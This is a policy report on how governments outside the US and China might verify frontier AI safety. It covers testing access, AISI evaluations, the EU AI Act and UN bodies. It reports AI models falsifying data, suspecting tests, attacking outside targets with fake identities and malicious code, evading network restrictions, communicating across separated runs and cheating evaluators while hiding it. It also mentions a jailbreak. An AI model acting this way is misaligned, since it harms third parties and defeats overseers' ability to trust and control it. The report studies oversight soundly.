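A rival's intelligence service could recruit inspectors from a small neutral country, even though they might seem less threatening than the rival's own inspectors. Because of this risk, the IAEA lets governments reject individual inspectors. Iran used that right in 2023 to exclude several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, so a rule meant to keep out spies can also deprive inspections of expertise.

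Concerns about secrecy do not always prevent outside inspection, however. China refused for years to let an American regulator inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, partly because the files might contain state secrets. In 2020 the US Congress passed a law that would force such companies off American stock exchanges if the refusals continued. China let the inspectors see the files in Hong Kong in 2022. It evidently found a way to protect the secrets once its companies risked losing their American listings. But the inspectors worked for the other leading power, and few countries have a stock market that matters as much to Chinese companies.

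### A deal between two

Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in New York shortly after the Council session, and Roytburg reported that they were expected to discuss AI. On 8 October the Center on International Cooperation wrote of "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" alongside coalitions of like-minded states and the UN's own processes, and suggested that all of these might eventually come together in the UN. For now, other states have no established part in the deal.

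A deal between the United States and China about AI incidents may be quite useful even without verification. If an AI agent escapes in one country and attacks a power company in the other, a quick explanation could prevent a military response. What third countries get from the deal depends mainly on what counts as an incident and who has to be told.

Nuclear history offers two models for who gets warned of an accident. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon, but made no such promise to the countries between them. In 1986, after the Chernobyl reactor exploded and the Soviet Union was slow to tell its neighbours, governments agreed a convention on early notification through the IAEA. It requires a country to warn any state that its nuclear accident might affect.

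Under an AI deal on the 1971 pattern, the United States would have had to warn China about a runaway agent that was threatening Chinese systems. If the agent had entered an Australian health database instead, no one would have been obliged to warn Australia, which would have had to rely on its alliance with the United States. Tanzania has no such alliance. A convention on the 1986 pattern would give both Australia and Tanzania a right to a warning, but not a right to see the logs.

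There are good reasons to begin with just the United States and China. They have most of the frontier compute, so an agreement between them would cover most of the problem. Each has something to offer in return for what it asks, and fewer people would see the secrets. A small group can also decide faster. The White House Accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay of 12 September, which urged companies to slow down and admit independent evaluators. WAICO took almost a year to get from proposal to signature and was not yet operating in November. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of a small group, because the accord was not binding and its auditors fall well short of the evaluators with complete access that Amodei had asked for.

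Two rivals can also verify each other thoroughly when they want to. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases for years, and the two countries had destroyed more than 2,600 missiles by 1991. A council of forty governments probably could not have done this as well.

But two rivals can agree on terms that suit them and leave other countries at risk. They might set a limit on training runs well above what either planned, or ignore a dangerous model that threatened only third countries. A government that saw none of the evidence couldn't tell whether the agreement was strict or merely convenient for the two rivals.

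The missile treaty also shows how a third state might gain a role in verification. American missiles stood in Belgium, Britain, Italy and West Germany, and the Netherlands had a base prepared for them, so all five governments had to sign a separate agreement letting Soviet inspectors in. They gained no right to inspect Soviet bases in return. American companies now run many data centres abroad, and a US–China agreement that covered them would likewise need the host countries' consent. Before consenting, a host could ask for a copy of the inspection results.

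### Courting the rest

Both powers also compete for the support of the countries they keep at a distance. The United States offers chips and models, and has considered telling its partners that other AI initiatives are incompatible with its own. China has promised developing countries 5,000 places for AI training and research over five years, and new cooperation centres for ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union and other groups, according to an analyst at an Islamabad institute writing in Asia Times (2026). In May, China's UN ambassador spoke to another such group, a UN "Group of Friends" for cooperation on building AI capacity (Fu, 2026, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*).

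If the 5,000 places were shared among only WAICO's 37 other members, each would get about 27 a year. That could staff a small testing institute in Togo, provided that the courses taught people to evaluate models as well as use them, though it would not transform a country as large as Indonesia. The Asia Times analyst thinks governments should engage with the offer, but warns that China might simply set the terms for smaller states. He also wants to see the training delivered before giving China credit for it.

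This competition makes independent inspectors harder to find. A government whose engineers trained in Shanghai, or whose hospitals run on American models, could lose access to training or technology if it votes against its supplier. Officials can work this out without any threat from the supplier. A country that depends on both powers may be more even-handed, or may always abstain.

Being courted also gives a government some bargaining power, at least for a while. In 1956 India and Brazil used their places in a small drafting group to win standing seats on the IAEA's board before the rules were fixed. WAICO's founding members are in a somewhat similar position while China is still setting up the organisation. Most of them had not ratified as of early November, and China wants them to. Before ratifying, they could ask for a published voting rule, a budget that does not depend on one country,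 and the right to test Chinese models before release. This tactic would not work with the United States, which is not asking anyone to ratify the White House Accord.

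## Who gets to test frontier models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests some American frontier models before their public release, and it did not need a treaty to do so. WAICO's members might ask China for similar access.

Model testing is the only kind of AI verification that any governments outside the two leading countries already carry out. Tests can show what a model can do and how it tends to behave, so testers could help enforce a rule against releasing models that make biological weapons easier to build. But they could not enforce a cap on the size of training runs, because that would require evidence from the data centre.

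### What testers can see

Two institutes can test the same model and reach different conclusions because the company gave one of them more access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) sorts access by how far testers get into the model, what the company tells them about it and how long they have. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access also shows them some of the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, such as the probability of each possible next word. White-box access lets them examine the whole model and retrain it.

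| What the company provides | What a tester can find out |
|---|---|
| The public product | Whether an ordinary customer can get dangerous help |
| The model before release | The same, while the company can still fix or withhold it |
| A version with safeguards off | Roughly how much the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether a failure came from inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance |
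| The model's internals | Abilities that questioning alone does not bring out |
| Internal test results and documents | Whether the company's safety claims hold up, and what it forgot to test |

Testers with limited access to a model can prove that it is dangerous, but not that it is safe. If the model breaks into a test network, they know it has that ability, even if the company told them little else. If it fails, it may still have the ability but have refused, run out of time or needed a better prompt.

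Time is often the scarcest resource for testers. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo later had three days with GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. But across Apollo's tests, the model's reasoning included remarks that it might be being tested in 41 percent of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51 percent at another. Apollo concluded that, given the short testing time and the frequency of these remarks, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

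Companies have reasons to limit access, because a tester who can retrain a model or study its filters learns how to defeat those filters, and one who works for several companies may carry secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues think that safeguards from other industries, such as supervised reading rooms, temporary accounts and non-disclosure agreements, could handle most of these risks. But a non-disclosure agreement would probably protect a company less against a foreign government than against a contractor, because governments are much harder to sue.

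### Britain's tests of OpenAI's models

AISI began work in 2023 and studied more than 30 frontier systems in roughly its first two years. The UK government describes AISI's testing team as the largest of any government-backed AI body.

In 2026 AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulation of a fictional company's computer network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the simulation and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weak spot planted for models to find, so they had to discover their own way in.

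The institute ran GPT-6.2 Astra without its cyber safeguards on this network between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released the model. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Both models had an easier task than a real attacker would. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But AISI thinks the models can probably do more than this test showed. Because the safeguards were off, the result also shows more capability than a member of the public could get from the model.

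OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6.2 on 17 November, four days after the tests ended, and AISI published its results two weeks later. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of its scale, and AISI's results support that rating. But OpenAI had defined the tier and decided how to respond to the rating. It released the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who wanted wider access. AISI could advise the company but could not block the model's release.

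AISI's advice can still be unwelcome. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra in September described the model as "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it more reliably does what people intend. AISI had put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. For example, it invented fake identities and made honest contributions to a software project so that the developers would later accept its malicious code. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

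OpenAI included these findings in its report. Later that month, AISI added that Astra behaved this way more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both descriptions may be accurate, since OpenAI and AISI ran different tests and Astra often suspected that the exercises were simulations. But a reader who had only OpenAI's tests would have formed a more favorable view of the model.

AISI designs its own tests and publishes its own conclusions. No other foreign government is known to do as much with OpenAI's newest models. The access that OpenAI and AISI describe would still count as black-box on Charnock and colleagues' scale, because the testers apparently couldn't examine the model's internals, although they had its answers, its written reasoning and a version without safeguards.

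AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "ongoing voluntary collaborations", so either company could stop. A company that stopped would lose expert testing and have to explain its decision to the British government and the press, which is probably enough to keep the collaborations going in ordinary times. The US government could also end them, and in June 2026 it issued an order broad enough to do so.

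### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic had been opening its most capable models to more foreigners. It widened access to Mythos, a model that it had at first kept to a small group, to partners in fifteen countries. In the weeks before it launched a related model, Fable 5, it worked with AISI, the US government and several private organisations, which spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the company's account of what happened next:

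1. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive. It ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees.
2. The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round Fable 5's safeguards.
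3. Anthropic looked at a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor software flaws, all of them already known. Other public models could find them too.
4. The company switched off both models for all its customers, Americans included.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Fortune (2026) reported that less powerful models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. The US government lifted the controls some weeks later.

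The government may have had a good case, but the partners in fifteen countries could not judge whether it did, because even Anthropic had received only verbal evidence. If officials believed that a flaw could turn a widely available model into a hacking tool, waiting to consult allies would have been reckless. Anthropic says that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, though through a transparent process set out in law.

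Britain's testers had recently examined the safeguards that Washington now distrusted, but nothing obliged the US government to ask for their evidence. The directive, as Anthropic described it, covered every foreign national, and the company mentioned no exemption for allied governments' testers. AISI certainly worked with Mythos 5 at some point, because in October it published an investigation into why the model had attempted an unsanctioned attack during testing. That does not show whether the institute kept its access in June. By then it had finished its pre-launch tests of Fable 5, so a short interruption would have had little effect on its work, but the same order a month earlier could have stopped those tests.

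The order also affected Americans, which gave the government a reason to lift it quickly, but the next order might not affect them. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers to consider whether they need controls that check their users' nationality. A company with such controls could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreign users, and far fewer American customers would complain.

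A middle power's access to a closed American model depends on both the company and the US government, so an agreement with the company alone is not enough.

### Models anyone can download

Many leading Chinese models have public weights, so an institute can test them without either consent. It can remove a model's safeguards and examine its internals for as long as it likes. This white-box access is deeper than any Britain is known to have had to GPT-6.2 Astra.

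AISI found that two of these models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. An institute in Nairobi or Jakarta could therefore use such models to study abilities close to the recent frontier and train its staff while it negotiated for access to newer ones.

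However, the delay matters a great deal for safety. About a few months separated GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt on Zero Energy, from GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded on every attempt it completed. AISI also warns that the comparison does not predict whether downloadable models will match the recent jumps in closed ones. A tester who finds a dangerous ability in a published model can do little about it, because copies are already in circulation.

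### Kenya's seat in the network

Governments that test models have their own group, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States founded it in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes.

The network works on evaluation methods. In July 2025, members published a joint exercise on AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. An earlier exercise covered ten languages, including Kiswahili. According to AISI, the network continued to outline best practice for evaluations when it met in Seoul in July 2026. The network has no treaty behind it, so it could not make a company hand over a model even if all its members agreed.

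Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, says that Kenya is the only member from the Global South, though some people would also count Singapore, one of the richest countries in the world. The seat gives Kenya some influence over how the world measures AI, which could last because institutes tend to reuse existing tests. But Britain's access to GPT-6.2 Astra does not give Kenya access.

Bilateral agreements vary in how much the governments share. In April 2024, Britain and the United States agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. They have since tested several together, including Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1 and, in 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3. Britain's May 2026 agreement with Australia's new institute covers best practice and research findings, but AISI's summary of it does not mention access to models.

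Australia has also signed an agreement directly with Anthropic. This may give it closer access to the models than it could get through Britain, but the agreement covers only one company, so it would not have helped when an OpenAI agent got into Australia's health statistics.

### What states without an institute lack

Most countries have no testing body. Talita Dias of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, interviewed 20 people who assess AI systems in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Dias's paper, *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, describes a gap between rich and developing countries in their ability to check whether an AI system is trustworthy.

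Language is a large part of why it matters who tests frontier models. Companies and institutes test mostly in English, which fewer than one in five people in the world speak. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in another language, and a tester working only in English would miss this. Africa alone has at least 1,500 languages. In June 2026, AISI published a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI, which covers five languages.

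Translation is not enough to fix this. One widely used test for bias covers age, race, religion and several other traits, but not caste, which matters a great deal in India. To adapt it, Indian researchers had to check the questions by hand, add and remove some, and have people confirm that the rest made sense locally. They also had to translate the questions into seven languages, verify the translations and devise new ways of scoring before they could run any experiments.

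Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation, who has worked in Malawi, gave an example of a dangerous mistake an AI system could make at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Some African women use a phrase that literally means "thrown away water" to tell a nurse that their waters have broken. A system that translates the phrase word for word could miss a medical emergency.

She was speaking at the launch of a research network for the Global South (Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026). The founders include Digital Futures Lab in India, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and ITS Rio in Brazil. They plan to develop tests in many languages, classify harms to women, write guidelines for governments that buy AI, improve evaluation methods and study whether AI tools help doctors.

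These are researchers and campaigners with no legal power, but they see the systems in use and so may find problems that a British or American institute would miss. At the summit, leading AI companies promised to share data on how people use their models and to develop tests in more languages, which would help. But a company that breaks the promise faces no obvious sanction. Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant described the general problem at the launch, saying "there is no penalty of not being safe".

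Some kinds of testing are less expensive than they seem. At the median price, a dozen runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000. Dias reports that access to closed models can cost thousands of dollars, which is a lot for a small charity but not for a government. AISI also gives away Inspect, the software it uses for many of its tests.

Skilled staff are harder to find. Experts took five months to build Zero Energy, and interpreting the results of such tests takes experience. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all its cyber evaluations. It has also found that a model's score can rise when testers give it more computing power, so a team on a tight budget may underestimate a dangerous model.

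Testing can also be hazardous. Agents being tested at AISI acted against real people and organisations, which a team of five might not have noticed. The institute investigated, disclosed the incident and tightened its security.

Many governments also have no legal right to demand anything from a foreign AI company, and some that could create such a right hesitate to do so. Dias lists fear of diplomatic backlash among the obstacles.

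### Pooled institutes

Countries with few specialists could share them through a regional institute, such as one for East Africa or Southeast Asia. The institute could build each test once for all its members and offer engineers a career that a ministry with two AI posts cannot. Languages often cross borders, so a good set of safety tests in Kiswahili would be useful to Kenya, Tanzania and several of their neighbours.

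Members would have to agree on what to test. Dias finds that scams are a leading worry in Southeast Asia, while Pacific island states care more about the environment and about control over data in indigenous languages. The questions used to test models for biological weapons risks are sensitive and only a few people should see them, so the institute would need rules on which members' staff could have access.

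Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Madras centre, pointed out at the New Delhi launch that AI safety networks were also forming in Africa, in China and through the United Nations. He wanted them to coordinate instead of competing. A company willing to spend a week with outside testers is unlikely to do so for six separate networks. A single body representing forty countries would have a better chance of getting access, though it would still need the company's permission.

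### Access as a condition of sale

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission the power to test general-purpose models without their developers' agreement. This power covers any company that puts such a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The Commission can demand documents from the company. If the documents do not settle whether the company is complying, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require access to the model, including the source code.

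If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. On paper, it has nearly every power that Britain's institute lacks.

The Act also lets member states pool their authority. Estonia alone could never force OpenAI to open a model. But if an Estonian regulator is investigating a high-risk product and cannot get information about the underlying model, it can ask the Commission's AI Office to obtain that information. Estonia gives up some control in return, since the Commission decides whether and how to use its powers.

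Companies and regulators still have to work out how much access is enough. Companies that sign the code of practice accompanying the Act must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The code does not define these terms. Charnock and colleagues suggest that they correspond to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Under that reading, a company releasing a much more capable model should offer at least grey-box access, while a minor update might need only black-box access. A company's lawyers could interpret the code more narrowly.

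Other large markets could copy the European approach. Dias reports that India and Brazil have the most ChatGPT users after the United States, with India accounting for 16 percent of its visitors and Brazil for 5.8 percent. Many of these visitors probably pay nothing, but a company that wants a global audience would not want to lose a fifth of it. Kenya could not apply the same pressure alone, because a company might skip the Kenyan market. If the members of the African Union passed matching laws and let one institute run the tests, companies would lose more by skipping them. That would take years, and a government that needs AI tools for its clinics now may not want to risk losing access to them.

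Even the EU's powers cover only models that a company places on the market, and some of the risk arises earlier, inside the company. OpenAI put special security controls on GPT-6 Astra before anyone outside the company could use it, because it judged that the model might already be dangerous. European testers have no clear right to examine a model at that stage.

The United States could also forbid American companies from giving the European Commission the access it demands. If the US government repeated its June 2026 order while the Commission was evaluating an American model, the company would have to break American law or risk a European fine for refusing access. It would probably obey the American order and withdraw the model from Europe. Europeans would then be unable to use the model, but people elsewhere could still misuse it to harm them.

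## United Nations bodies and leaders' declarations on AI, 2025–2026

The European Commission can demand access to AI models because companies want to sell in the EU market. Most other governments lack that leverage, but they have a vote in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In 2025 the Assembly set up two bodies for AI, a panel of scientists and a yearly conference. In the autumn of 2026, smaller groups of leaders signed two declarations. Neither the bodies nor the declarations gave any state the right to obtain a company's data or enter a data centre, but the leaders who signed in September asked for an institution that could "enable verification".

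### Forty scientists

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The Panel's 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They write one report a year, plus shorter briefs when they see a need. They summarise and analyse existing research but do not prescribe policy or cover military AI. The resolution gives them no power to question companies, read unpublished logs or visit sites. They have no budget. The UN must provide their support staff within "existing resources", and donors may make voluntary contributions if the sums are made public.

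More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Governments could nominate people, but the Secretary-General drew up the final list, with no more than two members of any nationality. One co-chair must come from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, as co-chairs.

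The first report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists eight members from Africa, ten from Asia, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. The other 15 come from Western Europe, North America and the countries the UN groups with them. The United States and China have two members each, together a tenth of the seats, although they hold most of the world's AI compute.

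Members' nationality is only a rough guide to where their expertise is based. The members listed for Iran, Senegal and Saint Kitts and Nevis have spent much of their careers at American universities.

On 12 February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the members of the Artificial Intelligence Panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The United States had asked for a recorded vote, and its delegate called the two new bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to the Russian member's links with state institutions.

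The United States lost the vote heavily, though it often loses Assembly votes by wide margins. About 70 governments did not vote, and the 117 that voted against the US position risked little, because a panel that reads published research does not threaten anyone's secrets.

Governments cannot edit the AI Panel's findings, which need no UN approval. At the UN's climate panel, by contrast, government delegates approve the summary of each major report line by line. This slows the climate panel down but makes its conclusions awkward for those governments to disown. The AI Panel can move faster, but any government that dislikes a finding can say it never agreed to it.

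### What the Panel could learn about OpenAI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Panel recounts how, between May and July, the agents got round network restrictions and communicated across test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The Panel drew on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR (an American non-profit that evaluates AI models), and wider research.

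Two months is quick for any international body. "The traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling," according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). But the Panel had incidents to analyse only because others had already made them public. If both companies had kept quiet, members could have asked for the logs but not compelled their release. The brief also notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, and this applies to the Panel too, because it sees only the incidents that someone decides to publish.

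Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the Panel treated a company's failure as a technical mystery. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and that ordinary liability law already gives governments enough reason to act. This is a little unfair, because the Panel's press release gives neglected "basic cybersecurity practices" as the immediate lesson, and the brief discusses liability, including how hard it may be to prove what caused a loss. But the criticism does point to a real gap. The Panel had no power to question staff or read internal messages, so it was much better placed to describe what the agents did than what OpenAI's managers knew.

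### What developing countries asked for in Geneva

The Global Dialogue is an annual conference of up to two days, held alternately in Geneva and New York. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of the discussion. Delegates do not negotiate a text.

El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first session of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

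Two sets of demands give a fair idea of what people from the Global South wanted. The first is the *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) by the South Centre, a Geneva-based intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. The second is a joint statement by two networks of campaign groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) describes the joint statement in detail.

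| Subject | South Centre | The two civil society networks |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Treat national data used to train AI as a sovereign resource | Let communities decide how others reuse their data |
| Money and compute | Set up a Global Fund on AI | Set up a global facility for public compute |
| Technology | Make technology transfer mandatory; promote open-source AI | Support locally led infrastructure and models |
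| Rules | Make national rules compatible, not identical | Adopt a binding treaty on corporate abuses; halt the sale and use of high-risk systems |
| Voice | Give developing countries a real part in setting standards, safety approaches and evaluation frameworks | Ask more of rich countries than of poor ones |

Most of this concerns development, computing power and a say in decisions. Neither statement includes a request for inspectors in American or Chinese data centres, a limit on training runs or a right to see companies' logs.

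India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, had similar priorities. It was the first summit in the global AI summit series to be held in the Global South. A May 2026 policy brief from the South Centre lists the seven themes of the summit's declaration, which 92 countries had signed by March. One theme is "secure and trusted AI", and the others cover areas such as economic growth, science, skills and access to AI resources.

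The outcomes in New Delhi were voluntary. The safety outcomes included a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. The AI companies that promised to share usage data and test in more languages are supposed to report their progress through a voluntary scheme.

In *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*, the Cape Town think tank Research ICT Africa calls the summit's commitments "minimal and operationally thin" and regrets that middle powers formed no new coalition there. The 2024 Seoul summit, by comparison, produced the statement of intent behind the network of testing institutes that Kenya later helped to found.

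### Is verification a priority for the Global South?

Most governments probably put capacity-building ahead of safety. The organisers of the Geneva session received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This finding covers all governments, including rich ones, so it does not isolate the Global South's priorities. But it is consistent with what the G77, the developing countries' group, said in January about connectivity, infrastructure and skills.

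This order is unsurprising, because a minister whose schools have no reliable internet will get more from a data centre than from a right to inspect someone else's. Even a new UN-backed commission, whose members include the presidents of Rwanda and other countries and the heads of Nvidia and Amazon, has prioritised the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

Some campaigners see the attention to frontier risks as a distraction. Research ICT Africa argues that global safety debates ignore harms already present in Africa, such as AI-enabled hate, discrimination and damage to elections. It wants developers held accountable from a system's design through monitoring after release.

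But that is also a demand for checks, though on different things. The civil society networks' call to halt high-risk systems, which their statement says include spyware, social scoring and remote face recognition, would also require someone to check that sales had stopped. Those checks would cover the governments that buy such systems as well as the companies that sell them, and some of those governments are in the Global South. A government might therefore be more willing to inspect data centres in Virginia than to let anyone inspect its own police cameras.

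The South Centre's last demand, for a part in writing evaluation frameworks, comes closest to verification authority as this report uses the term, because those who write the frameworks help decide what to measure. The South Centre also asks for institutions able to "test, evaluate and verify AI systems", though the stated purpose is to direct AI towards development. But a country that could test a medical chatbot in its own languages would have some of the people it needed to question a frontier developer's safety claims.

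Funding could connect capacity building with verification. At the New Delhi summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries. Testing institutes would need only a small share of such a fund. A larger bargain also has a precedent, since countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspections partly in return for civilian nuclear technology. An AI treaty that combined inspections with compute would attract more developing countries than one with inspections alone.

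The danger is that a leading power could also use the bargain to avoid inspections, by offering chips and training to governments that agreed not to press for them. Many governments would find that a reasonable trade.

### The September call

Some leaders from the Global South did ask for verification by name. On 21 September 2026, two days before the Security Council met on AI, Norway and Finland led a group of governments in publishing a joint statement. It has three requests, set out in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026):

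1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and "trusted evaluation".
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore" setting up an international institution. It would set standards, "enable verification" and call states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

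Leaders and ministers from 20 countries signed that day, along with the president of the European Commission. They included the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, the prime ministers of Singapore, Canada and Australia, the German chancellor, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The list stayed open, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries a day later. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by then. No leader or minister from Latin America signed on the first day.

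Kazakhstan's president signed too. In June his country had joined Pax Silica, the American initiative on AI supply chains, and in July it had signed the founding agreement of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Washington has considered telling its partners that such combinations are unacceptable. Kazakhstan evidently thinks it can maintain all three commitments, at least while the obligations are so light.

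The third request is the most important for verification and also the most cautious. The leaders want testing to be "mandatory" for companies, but they ask UN members only to "explore" an institution. To "enable" verification could equally mean sending inspectors or publishing an optional handbook for national agencies. The leaders did not propose a voting rule or a funding source, or say whether American and Chinese sites would be open to inspection.

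If the institution is to call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold, much would depend on who decides that the model has crossed it. OpenAI made that decision itself when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, on a scale it had designed. An institution that waited for a company's announcement would let the company decide when states are called together. Smaller countries would have real power to start an inquiry if the institution ran its own tests, or had to act when any member's testing institute reported a crossing.

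Kenya might benefit sooner from the second request. It already belongs to the network of testing institutes but lacks Britain's access to models, and "trusted evaluation" for all regions could mean that countries with access share their findings. But Kenya would then be relying on Britain's evaluation instead of doing its own.

### Nine governments and nine companies

France hosted the next attempt. On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a text, which the Government of the Netherlands published in full as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

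France, Britain and Japan, which had stayed off the September list, signed in Paris. But Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Türkiye did not, which left Sierra Leone as the only African government to sign. Google, Meta, SpaceX and all Chinese developers did not sign either.

The declaration is a diplomatic statement, so its promises are political and no court will enforce them. The promises also differ a good deal depending on who makes them.

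| Who promises | What they promise | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, researchers and developers | A common framework for evaluating frontier models, with findings published in a standard format | Covers only "non-sensitive" findings |
| All signatories | Compliance with safety standards, under official oversight and with independent evaluation | National authorities set or recognise the standards |
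| Developers | Disclosure of models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | No outside check on the disclosure |
| Developers | Support for evaluation by qualified independent evaluators | Only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements" |
| Developers | Ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use | Covers operations within their control |
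| Governments | Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Concerns must have reasonable grounds |
| All signatories | Sharing of information on serious incidents, and rapid alerts | They will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |

The evaluation promise matters most for verification, but its wording about existing practices weakens it considerably. Anthropic and OpenAI already let Britain's AI Security Institute test some models, and OpenAI gave the private testers at Apollo Research three days with GPT-6 Astra. Both companies can keep the promise without changing what they do. A government with no testing arrangement, such as Sierra Leone's, gains no claim to one. In September the leaders had asked for access "sufficient" to assess the risks, a standard that three days of testing might not meet, but the standard in the Paris text is current practice.

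On a more favorable reading, the clause might protect existing access for testers. If existing practice is the standard, a company that cut off Britain's testers would be departing from it. The clause would not protect that access from the US government, which was not in Paris and could repeat its order of June 2026.

It is also unclear which "national authorities" the signatories had in mind. An American company may have little to comply with at home. Tanner and colleagues describe a US executive order of June 2026 that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release and expressly rules out compulsory licensing. An American company that sells in Europe is subject to the European Commission's much stronger powers, but it would be subject to them even without the declaration.

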